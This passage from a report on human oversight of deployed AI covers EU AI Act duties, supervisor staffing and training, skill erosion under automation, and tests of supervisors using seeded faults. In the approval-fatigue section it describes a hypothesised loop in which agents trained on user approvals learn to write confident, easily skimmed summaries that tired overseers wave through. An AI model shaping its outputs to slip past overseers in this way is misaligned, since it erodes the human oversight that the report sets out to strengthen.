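A company gets more help from the original builder if it becomes the legal provider of the builder's system, which can happen when it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or builds an agent for a high-risk purpose. Under the amended Article 25, the original builder must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and technical access for testing, as far as the new provider needs these to comply with the Act. The original builder does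 not have these duties if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

A company that rebrands a recruitment tool may have a stronger legal claim to the tool's failure history than an employer that only uses it, although both have to supervise it. An employer can ask for the same three things in its contract with the vendor.

The Act also doesn't specify how many supervisors a deployer needs, how long to train them, or how to test whether they are competent. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Article 26, which may settle some of these questions.

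### A profile of a capable operator

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has published more practical advice. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* starts from the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed and describes the people and workplaces that could meet them, rather than interpreting the law.

The operator should know the subject the system makes decisions about. Someone who reviews a system that reads medical scans may need to be a radiologist, and someone who reviews credit scores may need to understand finance. The operator should also want the outcome to be fair and free of undue harm.

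Training should cover how the system works in general, what it can't do, and which controls the operator has. It should include real examples of wrong outputs, because research suggests that people who see failures in training rely less blindly on the system. Operators also need to know which mistakes matter most. A bank may worry about blocking honest customers' payments, while a breast cancer screening clinic will worry more about missing a tumour. Where there is no objectively correct answer, as in judging whether a comment is abusive, operators need written criteria.

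A well-trained operator can still fail in a badly run organisation. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

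The EDPS also describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without that protection. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

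Hiring conscientious people is not enough if their managers reward something other than careful supervision. A deployer can look for this problem by checking how often each team overrides the system and asking a few people who have done so what happened afterward. If nobody in a large office has overridden the system all year, it might be excellent, or the staff might be afraid to override it.

### Hospitals and local testing

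American hospitals show how much supervision depends on a deployer's resources. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

The government survey by Chang and colleagues gives higher figures for 2024. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 82% said they had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, while 79% said they had evaluated or monitored it after launch. Not all of the difference is necessarily progress, because the two analyses may have counted evaluation differently. Both rely on hospitals' own answers, which reveal little about how thorough the tests were.

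Hospitals commonly share responsibility for evaluating an AI model among committees, department heads and IT staff. This brings in several kinds of knowledge, but each group may assume that another is watching the model day to day. The nurses and doctors who see the model's alerts may not belong to any of these groups and need a simple way to report doubtful alerts to them.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

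A poor independent hospital is less likely than other hospitals to have predictive AI, and less likely to check it if it does. It may not be able to afford a data scientist, but ten such hospitals could share one. They would still need to test the model at each site, since Epic's second sepsis model required very different alert thresholds at different health systems.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

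Robotaxi companies employ people to help driverless cars remotely. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told US Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two Philippine cities.

The agents normally advise the cars rather than drive them. When a car's software cannot tell, for example, whether a road is closed, it sends a question, and an agent answers or suggests a route. The software can reject the suggestion. Waymo told Markey that agents hold driving licences, learn US road rules, and undergo background checks and drug tests. A separate team based in the United States deals with crashes and talks to the police. Tesla gives its remote staff more power. It told Markey that they could drive a car directly at low speed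 as a last resort.

Waymo designs its driving software and runs the service, so the system is builder-run, but the agents who supervise it from Manila or Michigan are not builders and may know little more about the software than a nurse knows about a sepsis model. The agents have an advantage over the nurse because the engineers work for or with the same company and can change the software when agents report a recurring problem.

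According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The car had sent the agent a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on, and the agent answered no.

The agent did not need to understand machine learning to answer that question. A clear view of the lights and enough time to check them would have helped more. It would also have helped to know exactly what the car would do after a "no". A supervisor can treat a step as routine if nobody has explained its consequences, as with the Patriot order to ready the launchers.

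It is hard to judge from the companies' statements whether one agent for 43 cars is enough. That depends on how often the cars send requests for help, how long each request takes to answer, and how many arrive at once. A power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights could trigger requests from hundreds of cars within minutes.

### Dividing the work

No single person is likely to have all the knowledge and authority that supervision requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the work into three layers, based on discussions among researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs. People in the systemic layer look for patterns across many outputs and change the system or the way people use it. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts.

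In one example, a hospital uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who spots a false alarm corrects the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer studies performance across many patients, and a committee can restrict the AI to certain groups. The clinical lead can suspend the AI for the conditions where it is failing, and then informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor.

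The table below adapts this division to four jobs and applies it to the invented insurer.

| Role | Main task | What the person most needs to know | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Check individual flags and correct simple errors | Normal behaviour, common false alarms, when to ask for help | A claims clerk |
| Domain expert | Decide difficult cases and notice harmful patterns | The subject, and what a mistake costs the people affected | A senior claims handler |
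| Technical specialist | Find the cause, adjust settings, contact the vendor | Data feeds, logs, recent changes, the system's known limits | An engineer in the IT department |
| Person with stop authority | Suspend the system and decide when to restart it | What stopping will do, and who can take over the work | The duty manager |

One person can fill several of these roles. A small deployer might combine the first two and pay an outside company for the third. Somebody on duty should always have the authority to stop the system, because otherwise the first reviewer may spend an hour looking for a manager while the agent keeps paying claims.

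Adding people can also weaken supervision. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each overseer would leave problems to the other. The deployer can reduce that risk by writing down who decides each kind of case and how long that person has before the case passes to someone else.

After a handoff, the technical role is usually the hardest to fill. Gaube and colleagues assign the systemic layer to people such as developers, who can retrain or redesign the system. A deployer's specialist can compare versions, search logs and change thresholds, but often needs the vendor for retraining or redesign.

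### What the job is like

Researchers have recently begun to study supervision as work that someone must do every week. Their studies are small and measure supervisors' experience more than the errors they catch, but the results suggest why capable people might supervise badly.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to supervise an AI that marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Although told to supervise the AI, most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless.

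Afterwards, participants thought of better methods, such as concentrating on students who had narrowly failed, on unusual answers, or on scores of zero and full marks, where they expected the AI to make more mistakes. They wanted to know the AI's weak points so that they could choose well. One said that switching from marking to supervising was difficult because "you don't have much information about the system." Supervisors who don't know how an AI was designed can therefore waste time even when it is working properly, because they don't know what is safe to skip.

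The screen also influenced what they did. One participant said the layout had made them fall back into their old habit of marking exams. Two groups responded by designing a screen without accept and reject buttons for each answer, so that supervisors would not feel they had to decide on every one.

A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), followed supervisors for longer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues accompanied eight university tutors for three months while the tutors supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymous conversations a week and commented on how the assistant had behaved.

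The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and did not know whether their comments changed anything. They had some reason for doubt, since the project used their comments to adjust the assistant only once, after about two months. One tutor said that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant should do. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another.

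In the ninth week, the researchers changed the tutors' software. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing odd examples gave them more contact with one another. Most tutors then felt more competent, but they still couldn't tell whether their corrections mattered. The researchers concluded that no screen design could make up for a missing link between a supervisor's correction and the system's behaviour.

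A handoff can easily break that link. When the home insurer's supervisor reports that the agent accepts old photographs, the report may go to a vendor that never replies. With little effort, the vendor could send a monthly note listing which reports led to a change and explaining why the others did not. The supervisor would also learn something about the design from these notes.

Eight tutors on one course can't represent supervisors in general, and mistakes in a statistics exercise are less serious than mistakes in a hospital. The tutors also did this work for only a small part of their week. Someone who reviews alerts all day would probably find the repetition harder to bear, and repetition is one reason people start approving things without reading them. The next section discusses this problem.

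### How many people a deployer needs

McClune argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Whether the initial cost is small depends on the hours of cover and the number of alerts. The figures in the following example are invented, except for Waymo's.

A deployer that wants one supervisor on duty at all times needs about five employees. A week has 21 eight-hour shifts. An employee who works five shifts a week, but is away for seven weeks a year on holiday, sick leave or training, averages 4.3 shifts a week, and 21 divided by 4.3 is 4.9. By the same calculation, Waymo would need roughly 350 people to keep 70 agents on duty.

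Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions a day and a filter flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000. At five minutes each, the flags take 83 hours to review. A reviewer who spends seven hours of each shift on this can handle 84 flags, so the deployer needs 12 reviewers a day. To cover all seven days of the week, it has to employ about 20.

The reviewers will spend most of their time on false alarms. If ten of the million actions a day are truly bad and the filter catches eight, two never reach a reviewer, and only 0.8% of the flags are real. Each of the 12 reviewers then sees a real problem about once every day and a half, among more than 100 false alarms.

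Halving the false alarms nearly halves the work, provided that the filter still catches the same eight bad actions:

| | Original filter | Half as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 1,000 | 504 |
| Real problems among them | 8 (0.8%) | 8 (1.6%) |
| Hours of review a day | 83 | 42 |
| Reviewers on duty each day | 12 | 6 |
| Employees needed for a seven-day week | 20 | 10 |

Someone who understands why the filter raises false alarms could therefore save the deployer more work than several new reviewers could do. At the insurer, for example, an engineer could have the filter compare addresses, so that neighbours' claims for the same burst pipe no longer trigger the duplicate-claim alarm.

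A stricter filter may also miss more real problems. If a reviewer costs £36 an hour, a five-minute check costs £3, and avoiding 496 checks a day saves £1,488. If the stricter filter misses one extra bad action each day, the saving is worthwhile only when that action does less than £1,488 of harm on average. That might be true of a misdirected email but not of a missed case of sepsis.

The daily average can also hide a busy period. If half of the 1,000 flags arrive within four hours, reviewers have 240 minutes to do 2,500 minutes of work. At least 11 of the day's 12 reviewers would have to work at once, leaving almost nobody for the other 20 hours. The deployer can hire more people, let the less urgent flags wait, or have the agent pause when the queue grows too long. It should decide which to do before the first busy day, because a reviewer with 200 flags waiting will be tempted to spend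 30 seconds on each.

First reviewers will need help with some cases. If they pass 50 flags a day to domain experts who spend 15 minutes on each, that adds 12.5 hours of work a day, or nearly two more people on duty. A deployer that doesn't budget for experts leaves the difficult cases to the first reviewers, who are the least able to decide them.

Random checks of unflagged actions rarely find the two bad ones the filter misses. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of the 999,000 unflagged actions every day would find a bad one every 500 days on average, and the checks would take as long as reviewing all the original flags. Random checks work much better for common errors, such as a fault that affects one action in 100. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, as well as a varied sample of the rest. To choose those cases well, the deployer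 needs to know where the system tends to fail, and the builder may be able to provide that information.

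## How supervisors lose the knowledge and how to slow the loss

Even if a deployer hires enough reviewers and trains them well, two years later they may know much less about the system than they did at the handoff. This can happen in four ways. Supervisors get out of practice because the system now does the work they used to do. Some of them leave. The builder updates the system, which makes some of what they know wrong. And after approving thousands of harmless outputs, they may stop looking closely at what they approve. These causes need different remedies, because extra practice won't replace a colleague who has left, and a new colleague won't help much if an update has made the training notes wrong.

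### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of the problem before most offices had a computer. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People keep the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
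2. Taking over requires skill in controlling the process and knowledge of how it behaves. Both fade without use, so an experienced operator who now only monitors may have become an inexperienced one.
3. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over in order to form one. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this.
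4. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong. The job then demands more skill than usual from a person who has had less practice than usual.
5. Nobody can watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone must then notice if the alarm stops working.
6. The computer has the job because it decides faster or better than a person. The operator can't check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

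Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A deployer may be tempted to cut training instead to save money once a system has run for a year without trouble.

Her paper relies on other people's experiments and reports no new ones. She also recognised that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down, and nobody needs the skill to take over. The argument applies most strongly to an aircraft in flight, or to any service that people depend on too much to switch off.

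### Losing a skill through lack of practice

Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, though only two said they at least sometimes practised without either the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to steer.

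The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. None of the 16 still practised this kind of navigation.

The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts for instrument faults and then made some instruments give false readings. When an altimeter was wrong, all 16 pilots said there was a problem, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Supervisors of other systems may likewise notice problems they can no longer diagnose, which is another reason to let them stop a system before they can explain what is wrong.

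Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment cannot prove that the pilots had once done better. All 16 said, though, that they had received thorough training in the older navigation method.

The evidence from medicine is more disputed. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking partly for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

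The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

But the centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said fatigue or a lack of time might explain the decline. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might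 have changed their habits instead.

The figures partly support his second point. The doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they had plenty of practice. If the tool caused the decline, it probably did so by making them look less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues also suspected that doctors who relied on AI became less motivated and less focused without it.

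*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss.

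The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may disappear after the tool is removed, which would not help a deployer that has no plans to remove its AI.

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm where the loss of knowledge became obvious only after the firm discontinued a program for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of long-lasting property such as buildings and machines. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not do the work without the program, and this caused major problems for clients.

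*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) traced skill loss under automation to complacency among both staff and the organisation. People paid less attention to what the software was doing, assessed its output less carefully, and did less to maintain their competence. Each habit can worsen the others, since people who understand less are less able to tell what to check. Workers and managers may all fail to notice the loss. One case doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that years of satisfactory output are poor evidence that anyone could still do the work.

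### Losing people

Bainbridge feared that automated plants were depending on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. The same could happen with the home insurer's claims agent. The agent's first supervisor sorted claims by hand for years before it arrived, but a successor who joins five years later may only ever have supervised the agent. The first supervisor can pass on the alarms, contacts and known faults, but not the experience of handling thousands of claims.

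In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends partly on judgment that designers learn from one another and from tests. They drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with designers. If design work stopped and the designers retired without successors, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" the weapons. A later generation would still have the physics and many documents, but would have to reinvent part of the work. A ban on testing could cause some of the same loss while the weapons still existed.

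MacKenzie and Spinardi were partly predicting, and they accepted that the uninvention would be incomplete. The United States has since had a smaller version of the problem. In the 2000s it needed to make more of a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last produced in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

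Engineers eventually found that a modern purification step was removing an impurity that the original material had needed. A well-organised handover would have saved much of the lost knowledge, but probably not this fact, because the original workers had not known that the impurity mattered.

### Losing track of a changing system

An update can make a supervisor's knowledge wrong even if the supervisor forgets nothing. Suppose the insurer's supervisor checks photographs with special care because the agent sometimes accepts old ones. An update then fixes that fault but makes the agent misread handwritten repair bills. The supervisor keeps checking the photographs, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the agent has improved. A newcomer without this habit might notice the misread bills sooner.

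Bainbridge observed that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until they no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI agent that quietly retries an unreliable data feed could produce normal results until the feed stops altogether. The supervisor would learn more if the agent reported each retry.

A deployer can measure this loss fairly easily if it has a list of what supervisors need to know. After each update, staff go through the list with the vendor and count the entries that are no longer true. If three updates a year each make a tenth of the entries out of date, supervisors will have to relearn more than a quarter of the list every year.

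### Approving without looking

People who use AI agents often have to do their own work while deciding whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent interrupts them with requests for permission. Nearly all the requests may be harmless, so people begin to approve them without reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see this approval fatigue as part of a wider problem in which "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising an agent takes attention and judgment, and that long use of AI wears down both.

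They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. Tired users are more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training could then favour agents that write such summaries, which even an alert supervisor would find harder to question.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiments. It relies on decades of research into other kinds of automation, but some of its evidence about agents is weak, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post by frustrated users. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that it is happening.

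People do adapt to agents, but not always in a way that helps. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had adapted partly by finding reasons to check less. To the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act while its user tries to keep track of a plan already in progress.

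Among the pilots, wandering attention and fading skill seem to be connected. Casner and colleagues asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the navigation computer was on, compared with 5% when it was off. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors without the computer, and this accounted for about 30% of the differences between pilots. The cause could run either way, since a pilot who finds navigation difficult may also find it harder to follow what the computer is doing.

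A deployer can look for approval fatigue in its records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether people spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Neither pattern is proof, because reviewers also get faster as they learn. Staff who know their manager is timing them can also leave each request open longer.

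Asking for fewer approvals is usually better. Suppose the insurer's agent requests permission 200 times a day, 180 of them for payments of £100 or less. The insurer could approve those automatically and have a person read the other 20 carefully. Even if every small payment were wrong, the insurer would lose at most £18,000 a day, and a daily cap could make that maximum much smaller.

### When AI writes the builders' code

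Builders can also forget how their own systems work. And they may never have understood some of the code if an AI wrote it and they only checked that it worked.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial by Anthropic of how AI help affects learning. Fifty-two mostly junior developers were given a programming task using a software library they did not know, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be chance.

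Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code for them. That comparison was not randomised, so the more curious people may have learned more anyway. The trial covered one short task and measured what people learned, not whether they lost an existing skill. But a builder who learns less while making a system will have less knowledge to pass on.

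Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about supervising AI-written code for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. One said that reviewing an AI's work took three to four times as long as generating it. Another could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace why they were written that way. In one of his projects, AI-written changes had piled up for months without enough review, and the team had to rewrite a substantial feature from scratch. A third described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

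In Naur's terms, perhaps no one ever held the theory of such a program, so a customer who asks for the person who understands it could find that there isn't one.

One interviewee proposed a less demanding goal, which the paper calls operational explainability. Developers would have to be able to diagnose the system and reconstruct how it works when necessary, using logs, diagrams and other tools, but they would not have to understand every line. Another interviewee thought the right standard depended on the stakes. A short-lived prototype might need no detailed understanding, whereas someone moving a company's database should understand every statement.

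The first idea is sensible, but its only support comes from one person, who later became a co-author of the paper. The idea also assumes that someone will still have the skill to diagnose a fault when needed, and that the system can wait in the meantime. A deployer could ask a vendor to show how long its engineers take to explain an unfamiliar fault from the logs.

Code written with AI is not necessarily harder to maintain. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment with 151 professional developers in which other developers later extended the code. There was no significant difference in maintainability between code written with AI and code written without it.

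### A simple model of the loss

A team loses knowledge when supervisors leave and when updates make what they know obsolete, and the shares that remain after each kind of loss multiply. In a hypothetical team where 20% of supervisors leave each year and updates make 30% of their knowledge obsolete each year, 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the original knowledge remains after one year and about 31% after two. Half of it is gone in about 14 months. In general, if *d* is the share of staff who leave each year and *u* is the share of knowledge that becomes obsolete each year, the share remaining after *t* years is ((1 − *d*)(1 − *u*))^*t*.

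The calculation assumes that:

- each person who leaves takes an average share of the knowledge, and nobody else knows the same things
- an update is equally likely to affect any piece of knowledge, whoever holds it
- both rates stay the same from year to year
- nobody learns anything new, and nobody who stays forgets anything or stops paying attention

The result leaves out learning, which would make a real team do better, and lost practice and attention, which would make it do worse. Changing one assumption at a time suggests which remedies would help this imaginary team most.

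| What the deployer does | Usable knowledge after two years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| Has those who leave pass on half of what they know | 40% |
| Makes sure that two people know everything from the start | 43% |
| Replaces two-thirds of what each year's updates make obsolete | 52% |
| Has leavers pass on half and also replaces two-thirds of what becomes obsolete | 66% |

The third row treats the two people's departures as independent. Each has a 36% chance of leaving within two years, so the chance that both do is 13%. Sharing the knowledge with more than two people adds little benefit, because updates will make 51% of it obsolete within two years however many people know it.

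Updates matter most in this example because they outnumber departures. Departures would matter more to a deployer with a stable system and high staff turnover. Deployers can substitute their own figures, but an average will not show whether the missing 69% includes a fact that someone urgently needs.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process. Operators need a realistic one only if they must learn fast, accurate reactions. According to Inside Science, some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the automation occasionally, and Casner's team recommended more practice in the air or in simulators.

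What people practise seems to matter as much as how often they practise it. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. The Polish doctors had frequent practice without AI, but their detection rate still fell. So a deployer shouldn't assume that one day of manual work a month will keep its supervisors competent.

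Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies, using faults known only to the trainer. At the insurer, a colleague could hide one cause of error in a batch of old claims and ask the supervisor to find it. Such exercises can also serve as tests, which the next section covers.

Manual work can be part of ordinary supervision. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people sometimes record their own decision before they see the AI's. The insurer might have four handlers do this for a combined 20 claims a day. This takes longer than approving the agent's answers, but each handler keeps sorting claims and can investigate any disagreement with the agent. Users may resist, since early evidence suggests that they dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

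Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks and regular changes of task to reduce fatigue. Both are sensible for anyone who reviews alerts all day, but the paper does not test them on people supervising agents.

### Rotation, briefings and overlap

A deployer can send a supervisor to work with the builders for a few weeks each year. Krancher and Dibbern's findings on software handoffs indirectly support this, and suggest that the supervisor should spend that time investigating faults with the builders. A vendor may agree to the placement only if the contract requires it.

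Rotation can compromise an independent check, because a person who has just helped design a feature may be reluctant to criticise it. ESMA interprets EU trading rules as barring a monitor from taking part in the trader's work. The deployer can assign someone else to check whatever the returning supervisor worked on.

Briefing supervisors at each update costs less, but just telling them about a change may not be enough, as the second 737 MAX crash suggests. They are more likely to remember the change if they have to use the information. The vendor could give them ten cases that the old and new versions handle differently, and ask them to predict what the new version will do before they see the answers.

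Overlapping tenures let a successor work beside the person who is leaving. Research on outsourced software suggests this as one remedy when a transfer stalls. Mockus's figures on successors' lower productivity indicate how much work might be lost after a poor handover. A team of five with 20% annual turnover loses one person a year. Hiring each successor three months early would add about 5% to the team's payroll.

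Many people give only a month's notice, and others fall ill or leave the same day, so a deployer can't rely on a supervisor to train a replacement after resigning. It is safer to give every supervisor a deputy who regularly does the job, even if the deputy spends most of the week on other work. The deputy can also cover for the supervisor during holidays.

### Deciding what to let go

Keeping every old skill would cancel much of the benefit of automation. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let go of obsolete skills, and that erosion becomes a problem when people are still accountable for work they no longer understand well enough to take over if the automation fails.

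A deployer can choose deliberately which knowledge to keep by asking what will happen if the system stops. The insurer's handlers can safely forget the sorting codes the company used before it adopted the agent. But if the plan for a week-long outage is to sort claims by hand, they must still be able to tell which families need help first. If nobody will pay for the practice this requires, the insurer needs a different plan.

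## Testing whether supervisors can still do the job

A deployer that trains, rotates and briefs its supervisors still has to test whether they can catch a fault and stop the system in time. It can plant known faults, time how long supervisors take to stop the system, and ask them to predict what the system will do. These tests are faster and less expensive than waiting for a real failure.

### Why a clean record proves little

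Suppose the home insurer's claims agent makes a serious mistake about once every two years, at random. There is a 61% chance that it makes none in any given year. In a year without mistakes, a supervisor who would miss every mistake has the same record as one who would catch them all.

Even when a mistake does happen, the record can make the better supervisor look worse. A supervisor who catches the mistake writes an incident report, but one who misses it may write nothing, and a customer who has received too much money has little reason to complain.

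An auditor using a checklist can confirm that a supervisor attended a course and that a stop button exists without learning whether the supervisor would notice a fault. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such checklists with experiments that measure whether supervisors catch errors. The experiments give better evidence, but they take money and expertise, and the results may not apply in other settings. The tests below are small enough for most deployers to run themselves.

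### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a way of measuring how well people pick out something they are looking for. For a supervisor, flagging a faulty output is a hit, letting it through is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. It separates sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports one.

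Both can be calculated from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

- sensitivity: *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- response bias: *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person with a higher *d′* is better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. A positive *c* means the person is reluctant to flag anything, and a negative *c* means they flag readily.

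Suppose two supervisors each check 20 faulty outputs and 100 sound ones:

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| Sound outputs flagged | 40 (40%) | 5 (5%) |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.5 | 0.6 |

A supervisor who flags almost every output can catch more faults than one who is better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. A test that counted only the faults caught would give the first supervisor the higher score. The deployer should therefore add sound outputs to the test, including some that look odd, and count how often each supervisor wrongly flags them.

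The deployer should choose between A and B by comparing the cost of a missed fault with the cost of a false alarm. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, A would miss one and raise 396 false alarms, while B would miss three and raise about 50. If each false alarm costs £3 to clear up, A is the better choice only when a miss costs more than about £520. To improve, A needs to learn what a fault looks like, whereas B may only need to be told that the insurer wants more flags.

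Someone who caught all 20 faults would have an infinite *d′*. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error planted to test whether supervisors catch it. For years, airports have used software that inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener detects it, the software immediately tells them that the image was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

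People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with road hazards, mammograms and simple letters. Trained radiologists and security officers show it too.

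People miss very rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened bags. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A supervisor who is excellent at catching common faults could still miss most faults of a kind that occurs once a year.

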